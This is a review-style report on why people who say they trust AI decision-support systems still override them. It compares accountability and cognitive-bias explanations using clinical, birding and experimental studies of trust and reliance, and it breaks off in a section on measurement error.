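# Why people who say they trust an AI system still fall back on their own judgement: accountability and cognitive bias

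## What trust and reliance are, and how a gap between them is measured

AI decision support is software that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. People often say they trust these systems but keep their own answer when the system disagrees. One explanation is that they expect to be held accountable for the outcome and find their own judgement easier to defend than a machine's. The other is that cognitive biases make them give their own view more weight than its accuracy deserves.

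Suppose a radiographer reads an X-ray of a wrist and finds nothing wrong. She has worked with the hospital's AI system for some time and would rate her trust in it as four out of five. The system marks this image as abnormal. She looks again, still sees nothing, and files the report she had already written.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 12 radiographers from across the UK to each read 18 X-ray examinations of the upper limb. For each examination, they then saw a heatmap of the areas that had counted most in the model's output, followed by the model's verdict of normal or abnormal. They rated their trust in the system from 0 to 5 and said whether its feedback would change their mind. Of the 216 answers, 2 were yes, 35 were maybe and 179 were no, and the answers were unrelated to the trust ratings. This is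 limited evidence of a gap between trust and reliance. The radiographers agreed with the verdict, fully or partly, in 193 of the 216 cases, so in most of the cases where they answered no, they had nothing to override. The answers also show only whether the radiographers said they would change their minds, not how many diagnoses changed.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Much of the research on AI takes its definitions of trust and reliance from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. Lee and See link the two using a general model of attitudes from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein,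 in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The radiographer believes that the system catches most fractures, so she trusts it and intends to take its verdicts seriously, but she still does not act on its verdict for this image.

Other factors can intervene at each step between trust and reliance. Lee and See mention workload, self-confidence, having no time to engage the automation, and effort that outweighs the benefit. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated moderately (0.425) with their tendency to follow its advice.

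Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude or an intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. Lee and See describe this definition as the most widely used, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still defines trust in those terms. *Trust Us* proposes a way to connect the two definitions, in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk she perceives, and the result is trust as an intention. If trust means being willing to act on the system's advice, then the radiographer does not trust it on this image, whatever rating she gave, and the definition itself removes part of the puzzle of why people don't rely on systems they say they trust.

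Some researchers count the behaviour itself as trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on explainable AI, cites an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, where "trust" meant the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine. By that definition, nobody can trust a system without relying on it. More recently, *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) applied the label "Trust" to the answers that physicians ranked first for reliance. Lee and See's usage has the advantage that researchers can test whether people who trust a system also rely on it.

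Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. A person can be high or low on each, which gives four combinations. Lee and See give examples of the two in which trust and reliance match. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and operators in some paper mills neither trusted the automatic controllers nor used them.

Students fairly often rely heavily on AI systems they have little trust in. One student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) knew that AI "hallucinates and makes mistakes" but used it a great deal because it was private and nobody would judge the question. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) points out that people may also rely on a system they do not trust when its advice is the best available.

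This report is about the remaining combination, high trust with low reliance. The same students showed it towards human experts, whom they trusted more than AI but consulted less. Physicians in the *Agentic AI* study came close to it with an AI model. In 112 of the 265 cases where they preferred the model's reasoning, they did not rank its answer first for reliance. The parallel is loose because preferring a system's reasoning is not quite the same as trusting the system, and ranking an answer is not the same as acting on it.

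### How researchers measure each

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. The 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues is common and gives each person a single score. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used a five-item scale with statements such as "I believe in the system". Scores depend heavily on the situation people have in mind when they answer. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, most of them from emergency and intensive care. Of these, 43 said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient, but only 25 said so about a critically ill one. Radiologists surveyed for *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* were much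 more willing to trust the tool when it agreed with their own reading than when it conflicted with it. People may therefore report high general trust because they are thinking of easy cases, even though it is in hard cases that they fall back on their own judgement.

Trust questionnaires can also include questions about behaviour. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, averaged three answers into a trust score, and one of the three was how likely the clinician was to act on the recommendation. Such a scale will tend to understate any gap between trust and reliance, because someone who trusts the system but does not intend to follow it scores lower on trust.

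Measuring reliance requires a record of what people did. In the standard two-step procedure, the participant answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and found this procedure in 20 of them. It yields three measures.

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It is easy to compute but can mislead, because two competent judges will often agree without either influencing the other. Küper and colleagues showed 24 images of skin lesions to each of 223 dermatologists, for a total of 5,352 classifications. In 2,853 of them, the dermatologist's first answer and the AI's advice were both correct. Such cases raise the agreement rate but provide almost no evidence about reliance.

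The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, so it leaves out cases where the two already agree. A decision against the AI's advice after seeing it is called an override.

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, weight on advice, which expresses how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the AI's:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

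Suppose a manager expects 100 orders next month, the AI system forecasts 140, and the manager settles on 112. The manager has moved 12 orders toward the AI's forecast, out of a gap of 40, so the weight on advice is 12/40 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it, though Küper and colleagues cut their values off at −1 and 1. If the person's first estimate equals the AI's, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero.

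Whether 0.3 is too little depends on who is the better forecaster. If the manager and the system make independent errors of the same typical size, and neither tends to forecast too high or too low, the best guess is halfway between their forecasts and the right weight is 0.5. If the system's typical error is instead half the manager's, the right weight is 0.8. A group mean of 0.3 is also ambiguous, because it can come from everyone moving three-tenths of the way to the AI's figure, or from three people in ten adopting that figure while the other seven ignore it.

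### When an override is a mistake

Overriding a system is an error only if the advice was right. Under-reliance, which the older literature on automation calls disuse, means rejecting correct advice, or leaving unused an aid that would improve one's results. Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong. Küper and colleagues' experiment shows how the accounting works. They told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate, and arranged for it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions. These are the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed in correctness:

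| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Justified switch | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified override | 487 |

The dermatologists switched in 221 of these 1,953 cases, or 11%. They kept their first answer in the other 1,732, and in 72% of those they rejected correct advice. With the AI's help they classified 65% of lesions correctly, about one percentage point more than without it. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have classified 79% correctly.

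The scoring makes reliance look somewhat lower than it was. The dermatologists answered on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted anything from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 58 on a malignant lesion therefore still appears in the top row, despite having taken a good deal of the advice. The counts show low reliance, but this is a gap between trust and reliance only for dermatologists who also scored the system high on trust.

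Choudhury and colleagues found something close to the reverse. Their 68 participants, mostly nurses, judged AI recommendations on short invented patient cases. They gave wrong recommendations lower trust scores than correct ones but still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones. They rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, including 26 for which the clinician recorded no answer. The tasks and professions in the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but together the results make it hard to say that clinicians in general lean one way.

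Studies still define appropriate reliance in different ways. About half of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed compare only the AI's advice with the final decision, so they count a participant as relying appropriately even if she already had the right answer and the AI agreed with it. Most of the others also consider the participant's first answer, as the table does. Thirteen of the 22 experiments report a measure of over-reliance and eight report a measure of under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis consider under-reliance somewhat neglected, and it is the more relevant measure for studying people who trust a system but override it.

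All of this scoring requires a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many real decisions nobody knows it. Rainey and colleagues, for example, had no established diagnoses for their images and used the radiographers' own majority view as the correct one, so an override that most of them favoured could never count as a mistake. Even when the right answer is known, the score doesn't show the reasoning behind the decision. A radiographer who rejects correct advice may have misjudged whether she or the AI was more accurate (an appraisal error), or judged this correctly and still followed her own judgement (an intent error).

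### Accountability for the outcome and for the process

Accountability is a person's expectation that she will have to justify a decision to others who can reward or punish her. Under outcome accountability, they judge how the decision turned out. Under process accountability, they judge how she reached it, including what evidence she considered and whether her reasons hold up.

Benk and Sokol use an example to distinguish the quality of a decision from its outcome. A hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, asks an AI tool for the shorter path. The tool answers correctly and the hiker takes that path, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The decision may have been sound given what the hiker knew, but Benk and Sokol concede that most people would find it absurd to call it a success. Similarly, if a radiographer is accountable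 for outcomes and misses a fracture, having weighed the system's output carefully will not help her much. If she is accountable for the process, she needs a reason whether she accepts the output or sets it aside.

Neither a trust score nor a switch rate can show whether accountability or cognitive bias led someone to fall back on their own judgement. A radiographer who dreads having to explain a changed diagnosis and one who overrates her own judgement will both leave their reports unchanged, and both decisions will count as overrides. To tell the two causes apart, researchers have to vary whom the decision maker answers to, or for what, and see whether the behaviour changes. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review are not well suited to this, because 20 of the 22 recruited lay participants, mostly online crowd workers, who rarely have to answer to anyone.

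## What users say: interviews and surveys

Interviewers can ask people directly why they check or override a system they trust. One early, clear example is a study of bird watchers, few of whom have to answer to anyone for a mistake. For *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The participants' knowledge of birds and of AI ranged from low to high. The researchers asked them how far they trusted the app, how they judged whether an identification was correct, and whether they would use it in two hypothetical situations with higher stakes.

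Most participants said that Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten and that they trusted it, partly because of the lab's reputation. They still did not accept every identification. They were more suspicious when the app named a species rare in the area, or when the bird was one of the small brown ones that even ornithologists struggle to tell apart. Some compared their photo with the app's reference pictures, went looking for the bird they had heard, or asked more experienced birders. Four disregarded identifications they could not confirm. A few knew too little about birds to check the identifications. One said the app had been perfect so far, but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes."

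No participant described deciding against using Merlin in ordinary birding, but they were divided about two imagined situations. In one, a vet cannot choose a treatment for a sick bird without knowing its species. Some participants would have recommended the app because it could do no harm. Others would not. One reasoned that if a keen birder and a vet could not identify the bird, the app would fail too, and another that the developers had probably not trained it on sick birds. In the other situation, a game show with money at stake, several would have chosen the app for a bird call or a quick answer but preferred a field guide or other birders if they had time.

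These reasons all concern accuracy and the difficulty of the task. People therefore hold back from relying on a system they trust even when they have little to fear from other people's judgement, so accountability cannot be the whole explanation. Much of the birders' checking looks like good sense, so it doesn't show that they were biased.

### Clinicians: "trust, but verify"

In the survey of acute-care clinicians by Darla and colleagues, 45 of the 57 respondents (79%) agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, while 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. A clinician can think that explanations would raise her trust whether or not she finds AI reliable now, so the difference is weak evidence for Darla and colleagues' view that trust depends on transparency. The answers about reliability are more informative. They averaged 3.35 out of 5, not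 far above neutral, so many of these clinicians had no strong trust for their behaviour to contradict. Of the 57, 35 had never used AI in clinical practice.

Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts and interviewed them. An emergency physician described their attitude as "trust, but verify" and said the output had to make logical sense. A nurse said, "I only trust AI 50%," and still went through the reasoning alone. Several worried about the data going into the system, such as unreliable vital signs, and wanted to be able to override its recommendations.

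Blame is far more prominent in interviews from Jordan. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions. The interviewers asked everyone about trust, accuracy and accountability, among other topics. No participant knew of a Jordanian law on the clinical use of AI, and a consultant psychiatrist said this made every AI-assisted decision feel "like standing on sand". The psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a wrong recommendation. A senior cardiologist said that people will also ask why a physician didn't follow the AI's advice if the patient does badly. Many participants said that, without clear rules on liability, they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice whatever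 the AI recommended.

That last answer is the most direct support for the accountability explanation in any of these interviews. But the cardiologist's dilemma complicates that explanation, because if people will blame a physician for a bad outcome whether she follows the AI or overrides it, fear of blame gives her no reason to prefer her own view. Falling back on usual practice protects her only if others judge departing from it more harshly than departing from the AI's advice.

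American physicians also described fearing blame whether they followed an AI or overrode it. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from a single health system in early 2022, well before the current generation of AI systems. They asked about the benefits and risks of AI in invented cases, such as a tool that identifies patients at risk of suicide. The physicians were cautiously optimistic overall. One psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault". A family doctor imagined seeing no immediate danger in a patient the tool had flagged, and worried about legal liability for ignoring the warning if the patient then died by suicide. In that case, fear of liability is a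 reason to follow the AI. The interviews show only that physicians have such fears, but experiments with mock jurors can test whether the fears are accurate.

### Duty, explanation and expertise

Clinicians also say they owe the patient their own judgement. For *AI in medical diagnosis* (2024), Göndöcs and Dörfler interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma. None had used AI with patients. Twelve were very keen to, but all 17 said the physician must make the final decision and take responsibility for it. Göndöcs and Dörfler concluded that the dermatologists were worried about their patients and their professional integrity rather than their jobs.

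Duty to the patient, like liability, can lead a doctor to follow the AI. One dermatologist said that if the AI indicated melanoma, they would have the growth removed for safety even if they saw something less serious. A doctor who reasons this way will tend to follow alarming advice and override reassuring advice, so their switch rate could be high or low depending on which kind the system mostly gives.

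People also fall back on their own judgement when they cannot explain the AI's advice to anyone else. Nouis et al. (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service. A senior doctor who could not see the logic behind an alert asked, "how do I explain that to my patient?" A junior doctor who used AI to read chest X-rays feared that if it wrongly recommended invasive tests, "patients might blame me, not the system". This is close to process accountability, because the doctor needs a reason she can state, and the software's output is a weak one. If this drives overrides, doctors should override less often when the system gives them an explanation they can pass on.

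In the same interviews, 28 of the 40 participants said that clinicians should bear responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 said that clinicians should share it with AI developers or institutions; some said both. These views about who should be responsible don't explain why someone would override an AI system in a particular case.

The remaining reason is confidence in one's own expertise. A consultant neurologist in Jordan described clinical judgement as a combination of what patients say, how they look and 20 years of similar cases, and said that no algorithm would ever process all of that. A second-year emergency physician in the same study found AI reassuring and compared it to "a silent supervisor". Senior staff may therefore override AI more often than junior staff. Whether they would be right to do so depends on how their accuracy compares with the system's, which neither doctor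 could determine by introspection.

### Outside medicine

Comparable interviews outside medicine are fewer, and several describe a different problem. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management who had all used an AI system at work for at least three months. The clinicians had the final say, and one radiologist called the human "still the gold standard". For the bankers and loan officers, an automated system approved or refused the loan, and they had to explain its decision to the customer. Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for cases where the worker remains accountable for an outcome that the AI has partly or wholly decided. Accountability can make people fall back on their own judgement only where they have the authority to act on it.

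Concern about responsibility can also lower trust itself. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) describes a pilot in which municipal staff asked who would be responsible if an AI-generated recommendation was wrong. The project team began logging every recommendation with its time, model version and data sources, and reports that this raised the staff's trust ratings, which averaged 4.4 out of 5. If worries about responsibility lower trust ratings, a researcher looking for people with high trust but low reliance will miss some of those most affected by accountability.

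*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania and describes judicial resistance to a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that researchers know little about how judges respond to them. These findings show a gap between trust and reliance only if the judges trusted the tools.

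Child-welfare workers often distrusted algorithms whose results missed important context. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports that this problem came up in 14 of its interviews, or 70%. One assessment, for instance, considered only the last 30 days. A worker who sets such a result aside because she distrusts it is acting in line with her attitude.

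### Is conditional trust a gap?

People in these interviews often attach conditions to their trust in AI. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) interviewed professionals in cardiac risk reduction. One participant trusted AI a lot for descriptive statistics but would probably not ask it about correlations. If this person ignored the AI's correlations, that would be consistent with the trust they described.

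A person who has high trust in a system overall may even need to reject some of its answers. Suppose two species look alike, and 99 of every 100 local sightings are of the common one. An app identifies either species correctly 90% of the time and otherwise names the other one. In 1,000 sightings, the app correctly identifies 9 of the 10 rare birds but also labels 99 of the 990 common birds as rare. Its reports of the rare bird are therefore right in only 9 of 108 cases, or about 8%, so a birder who believes the app is 90% accurate would still be right to doubt them. The Merlin users who distrusted rare identifications were following roughly this logic, but Merlin can also use location and season, so they may have been correcting for rarity that the app had already taken into account.

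"I trust it if I can check it" is harder to classify because the classification depends partly on how trust is defined. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as holding "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other party. By that definition, a person who accepts only what she can check does not trust the system, so there is no gap between her trust and her behaviour. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who build or manage AI systems and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions. Several of them similarly thought that trust arises only when a task is too complex for the person to judge the recommendation herself. Lee and See's definition is more permissive, because someone can believe that a system will help her and still check its work.

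On either definition, there is a true gap only if the person trusts the system for this kind of case, finds her conditions met, and still overrides it rather than just checking it. The four birders who disregarded unconfirmed identifications show conditional trust, because their condition was not met. The Jordanian professionals who would ignore the AI to protect themselves come closer to a true gap, since some of them might do so while believing its advice was correct, which would be an intent error. However, Abu Assab and colleagues count clear accountability among the conditions for their participants' trust.

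It also matters what a person checks the system's advice against. A birder who compares her photo with a reference picture, or asks another birder, gets new evidence that could change her mind. The radiographer with the wrist X-ray looked at the same image and saw nothing again. If she accepts the system's advice only when her own reading confirms it, she will reject it in exactly the cases where it could have corrected her. She may sincerely describe this as "trust, but verify", but the advice has almost no influence on her decisions. A better check also takes more time. In Vereschak and colleagues' interviews, one participant affected by AI decisions remarked that anyone with time to go through the explanations would have made the decision themselves.

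### What people can report about their own reasons

Interviews will tend to overstate accountability relative to bias, because people can report a fear of blame but not a bias they are unaware of. To someone who gives her own view too much weight, it seems that she has looked at the case and the machine is wrong. If asked why, she will mention her experience or the context that the system missed, as an unbiased expert would. Counting how many participants mention accountability or bias therefore cannot correct the overstatement.

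Kim and colleagues noticed that the birders expected the Merlin app to struggle with the same birds that people find difficult, although research suggests that AI models make different mistakes from humans. If the birders were wrong about Merlin, some of their sensible-sounding overrides were appraisal errors. Identifying those errors would require comparing the birders' decisions with the true species.

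Interviewers' questions add to the imbalance. Abu Assab and colleagues included accountability in their interview guide, and Nouis et al. made it one of five categories before they began coding, so both were likely to hear about it. But Abu Assab and colleagues report that participants also raised the subject unprompted. Kim and colleagues asked the birders what they stood to lose and heard mostly about disappointment. Birders have less to lose than doctors, though, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the questions.

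People may also cite accountability because it sounds more respectable than their actual reason for preferring their own judgement. A doctor who dislikes being second-guessed by software can truthfully say that she is responsible for the patient. Göndöcs and Dörfler came close to testing this. The dermatologists they interviewed said that patients would not accept a diagnosis from an AI system, but had not asked any patients. Göndöcs and Dörfler wondered whether it was really the doctors who needed an explanation. The setting may have encouraged respectable answers, because Göndöcs, who conducted the interviews, was operational director of the clinic where 11 of the 17 dermatologists worked.

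Clinicians may also understate accountability because fear of a lawsuit sounds worse than concern for a patient. Some of those who spoke of duty may have been thinking of liability, which makes the split between duty and liability especially uncertain.

Finally, many of these people were predicting what they would do. The dermatologists had no clinical experience with AI, Stroud and colleagues used invented cases, and one general practitioner in Jordan said, "I do not know what I would be trusting." Such predictions can change depending on the question. Darla and colleagues' survey respondents trusted AI less for sicker patients. But when Darla and colleagues took five clinicians through an imagined case of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the clinicians were sceptical of AI for the routine early steps and more open to it for the complex decisions that followed.

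## How closely stated trust predicts reliance

Interviews show what people believe about their own behaviour. To check those beliefs, researchers give people a trust questionnaire, record how often the same people follow a system's advice, and compute the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means trust and reliance rise together in a straight line, and 0 means trust scores don't help predict who follows the advice. A negative value means people who trust the system more tend to follow its advice less.

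Suppose half of a group trusts a system and half of the group follows its advice. If the correlation between trusting and following is 0.2, then 60% of those who trust the system follow its advice, compared with 40% of the rest. If it is 0.4, the figures are 70% and 30%, so three in ten people who trust the system still don't follow its advice.

### Studies of automation

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and described the average correlation across people as "quite low". An earlier version of the review, in Patton's (2023) dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found 14 articles and an average correlation of 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so trust accounted for only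 about 2% of the differences in how much people used the automation.

The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but both extremes come from tiny samples, of 18 and 6 people respectively. With six people, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. In the largest sample, of 360 people, the correlation was 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and 0.09 when it did more.

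Trust was somewhat better at predicting how closely people watched the automation. In the few studies that tracked where people looked, the average correlation was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to check it less, though the samples were again small. Still, people's stated trust may be a fair guide to how closely they check a system but a poor guide to what they will do when they disagree with it.

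Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's accuracy. Higher accuracy raised both trust and use, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. If the same holds for AI, the gap between trust and reliance could widen as systems improve. The factor of two is not very informative, however, because it depends on how one equates a step on a questionnaire with a percentage of decisions.

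These experiments also suggest one reason the correlations across people are so low. A system's accuracy affects both trust and use, but accuracy does not vary when everyone in a study works with the same system. The correlation then reflects only differences between people, such as their skill, their habits and how generously they fill in questionnaires.

### Studies of AI advice

Newer studies of AI find somewhat higher correlations, though still modest ones. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, gave each of 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms. The participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor in the next few days, and waiting. They then read advice written by o3, an OpenAI model, chose again, and filled in several questionnaires. For 146 of them, the first choice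 had differed from the AI's, so they had the opportunity to switch. These are the correlations between their trust scores and whether they switched:

| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Correlation (95% interval) | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to Trust Scale | Technology in general | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.23) | Under 1% |
| Trust in Automated Systems Survey | The system | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.39) | 6% |
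| TAIGHA trust items | This piece of advice | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) | 12% |

The preprint, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), had put the last correlation at 0.37, or about 14% of the variation.

The closer the questions came to the decision, the better the answers predicted it, although the last two intervals overlap a good deal. This fits the surveys of clinicians and radiologists, whose trust depended heavily on the case they had in mind.

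Two features of the study probably raised the figure of 0.35. Some TAIGHA items nearly measure reliance itself, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice." Participants also answered the items after making their final choice, and someone who has just followed advice has a reason to say she is comfortable with it.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, recorded 15 decisions per person instead of one. They recruited 300 people online and analysed data from 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI's predictions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, were right for 11 of the 15. Scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.25 with the agreement rate and, among the 146 participants who had answered before seeing each prediction,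 at 0.25 with the switch rate. Trust therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in each measure.

Some factors in this experiment affected trust and reliance differently. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less but followed it just as often. Having to answer first made people accept more of the AI's wrong predictions but had no overall effect on how much they said they trusted it.

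People's reliance on an AI system can also depend more on what they are told about its accuracy than on how much they trust it. In *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026), 149 people judged patterns in abstract figures with an AI's help. The correlations between trust and reliance were "notably low", and participants' reliance matched the level of accuracy given for the AI in the instructions.

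This kind of matching can lead people to override an AI even when they trust it. Suppose someone fully believes that an AI is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and so follows it 80% of the time. If she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, she will be right in only 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if she always followed it.

Trust was also a poor predictor of reliance when people had two advisers at once. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both. Among those who took advice, the ones who liked the aid better than the person came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking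 nor trusting the aid more than the person predicted which of the two they relied on.

### Comparing people, and following one person over time

The main contrary result comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), which reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the switch rate. In the study, 60 laypeople answered science questions and 20 doctors made diagnoses from written symptoms. Each participant answered 30 problems, both before and after seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

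Srinivasan and Thomason took the cases where a participant had first disagreed with the AI and grouped them by the participant's most recent trust rating. They then correlated the ratings with the average switch rate for each rating. Averaging removes most of the scatter that keeps the correlations in other studies low. For example, if people switch in 30% of disagreements when their trust is 0, in 34% when it is 1, and so on up to 70% when it is 10, the averages lie on a straight line and their correlation with trust is 1. If all the ratings are equally common, the same behaviour gives a correlation of only 0.25 between trust and individual decisions.

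Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When they had at first disagreed with a correct diagnosis, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. Trust clearly made a difference, but doctors often rejected correct diagnoses even when their trust was not low. Srinivasan and Thomason also could not accurately estimate people's trust from the record of their interactions with the AI, which should have been easy if trust and reliance were nearly the same thing.

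Repeated ratings can also show how one person's reliance changes as her trust rises and falls. A single questionnaire can only compare her with other people, and the two comparisons may give opposite results. Suppose one radiographer's trust rises from 7 to 9 while her switch rate rises from 20% to 40%, and a colleague's trust rises from 3 to 5 while his switch rate rises from 50% to 70%. Each relies on the system more as trust grows, but the more trusting radiographer relies on it less than her colleague does, perhaps because she is better at reading X-rays or gives everything high marks.

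This report is about people who say they trust a system and still override it, so following each person over time is more relevant than comparing different people. *Adjust for Trust* only partly does this, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions of all the participants in each task. The low trust ratings may come mostly from a few distrustful people, and the high ratings from others.

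Experience with a system may also make stated trust a better guide to behaviour. *Algorithm aversion?* (2022) reports an experiment in which 389 people forecast demand for a product and could then revise their forecasts after seeing a second one. Half believed the second forecast came from a colleague, and half believed it came from an algorithm. At first, people who trusted the colleague more gave the colleague's forecast more weight, but trust in the algorithm did not predict how much weight people gave its forecast. After one round of feedback on accuracy, trust predicted the weight people gave the advice in both groups. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants had feedback after every problem, while Spillner and colleagues' participants had none until the end, which may partly explain why their results look so different.

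Feedback could also lower trust with little change in reliance. Some of the forecasters received advice that was about as accurate as their own forecasts. Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, trusting beliefs fell from 5.09 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale, but the average weight on the advice barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. Among those who thought it came from a colleague, trusting beliefs fell by a similar amount and the weight dropped from 0.44 to 0.28. The algorithm group behaved more sensibly than one would expect from its trust scores, since the right weight for an equally accurate, independent adviser is about 0.5.

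### Low trust with high reliance

A low correlation can also come from people who follow systems they do not trust. In an experiment with 156 people by Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues (2021, *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?*), participants trusted incorrect advice less but still changed their answers in response to it. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because someone with moderate trust in an adviser should still give the advice some weight.

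*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking gap between stated trust and reliance. In the first experiment, students discussed five two-option questions with an AI model. For 37 of the students, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer every time. In the fifth, the model argued against the student's own answer, and the student adopted the model's answer in 61% of cases. Afterwards, these students rated the model's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

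The 61% is less dramatic than it looks because the student had been very unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues calculated that around 40% would have switched by chance. In the fourth conversation, where the student had felt much surer, only 35% of those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. The reliability rating also asked how likely the student would be to follow the model's advice in a real situation, whereas a wrong answer in the experiment had no consequences. Even so, 61% is well above chance, given that the model had been wrong every time.

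*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* found that among students who relied heavily on AI despite having little trust in it, trust depended on how knowledgeable a source seemed, while reliance depended on how socially easy it was to ask. People like these lower the correlation between trust and reliance, but so do people who trust a system and override it, so an average correlation of 0.15 can't show which group is more common.

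### How much is measurement error?

Part of the weakness of these correlations comes from the measures. In statistics, the reliability of a measure is how consistently it gives the same result for the same person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance errors in either measure lower the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of reliance measure)

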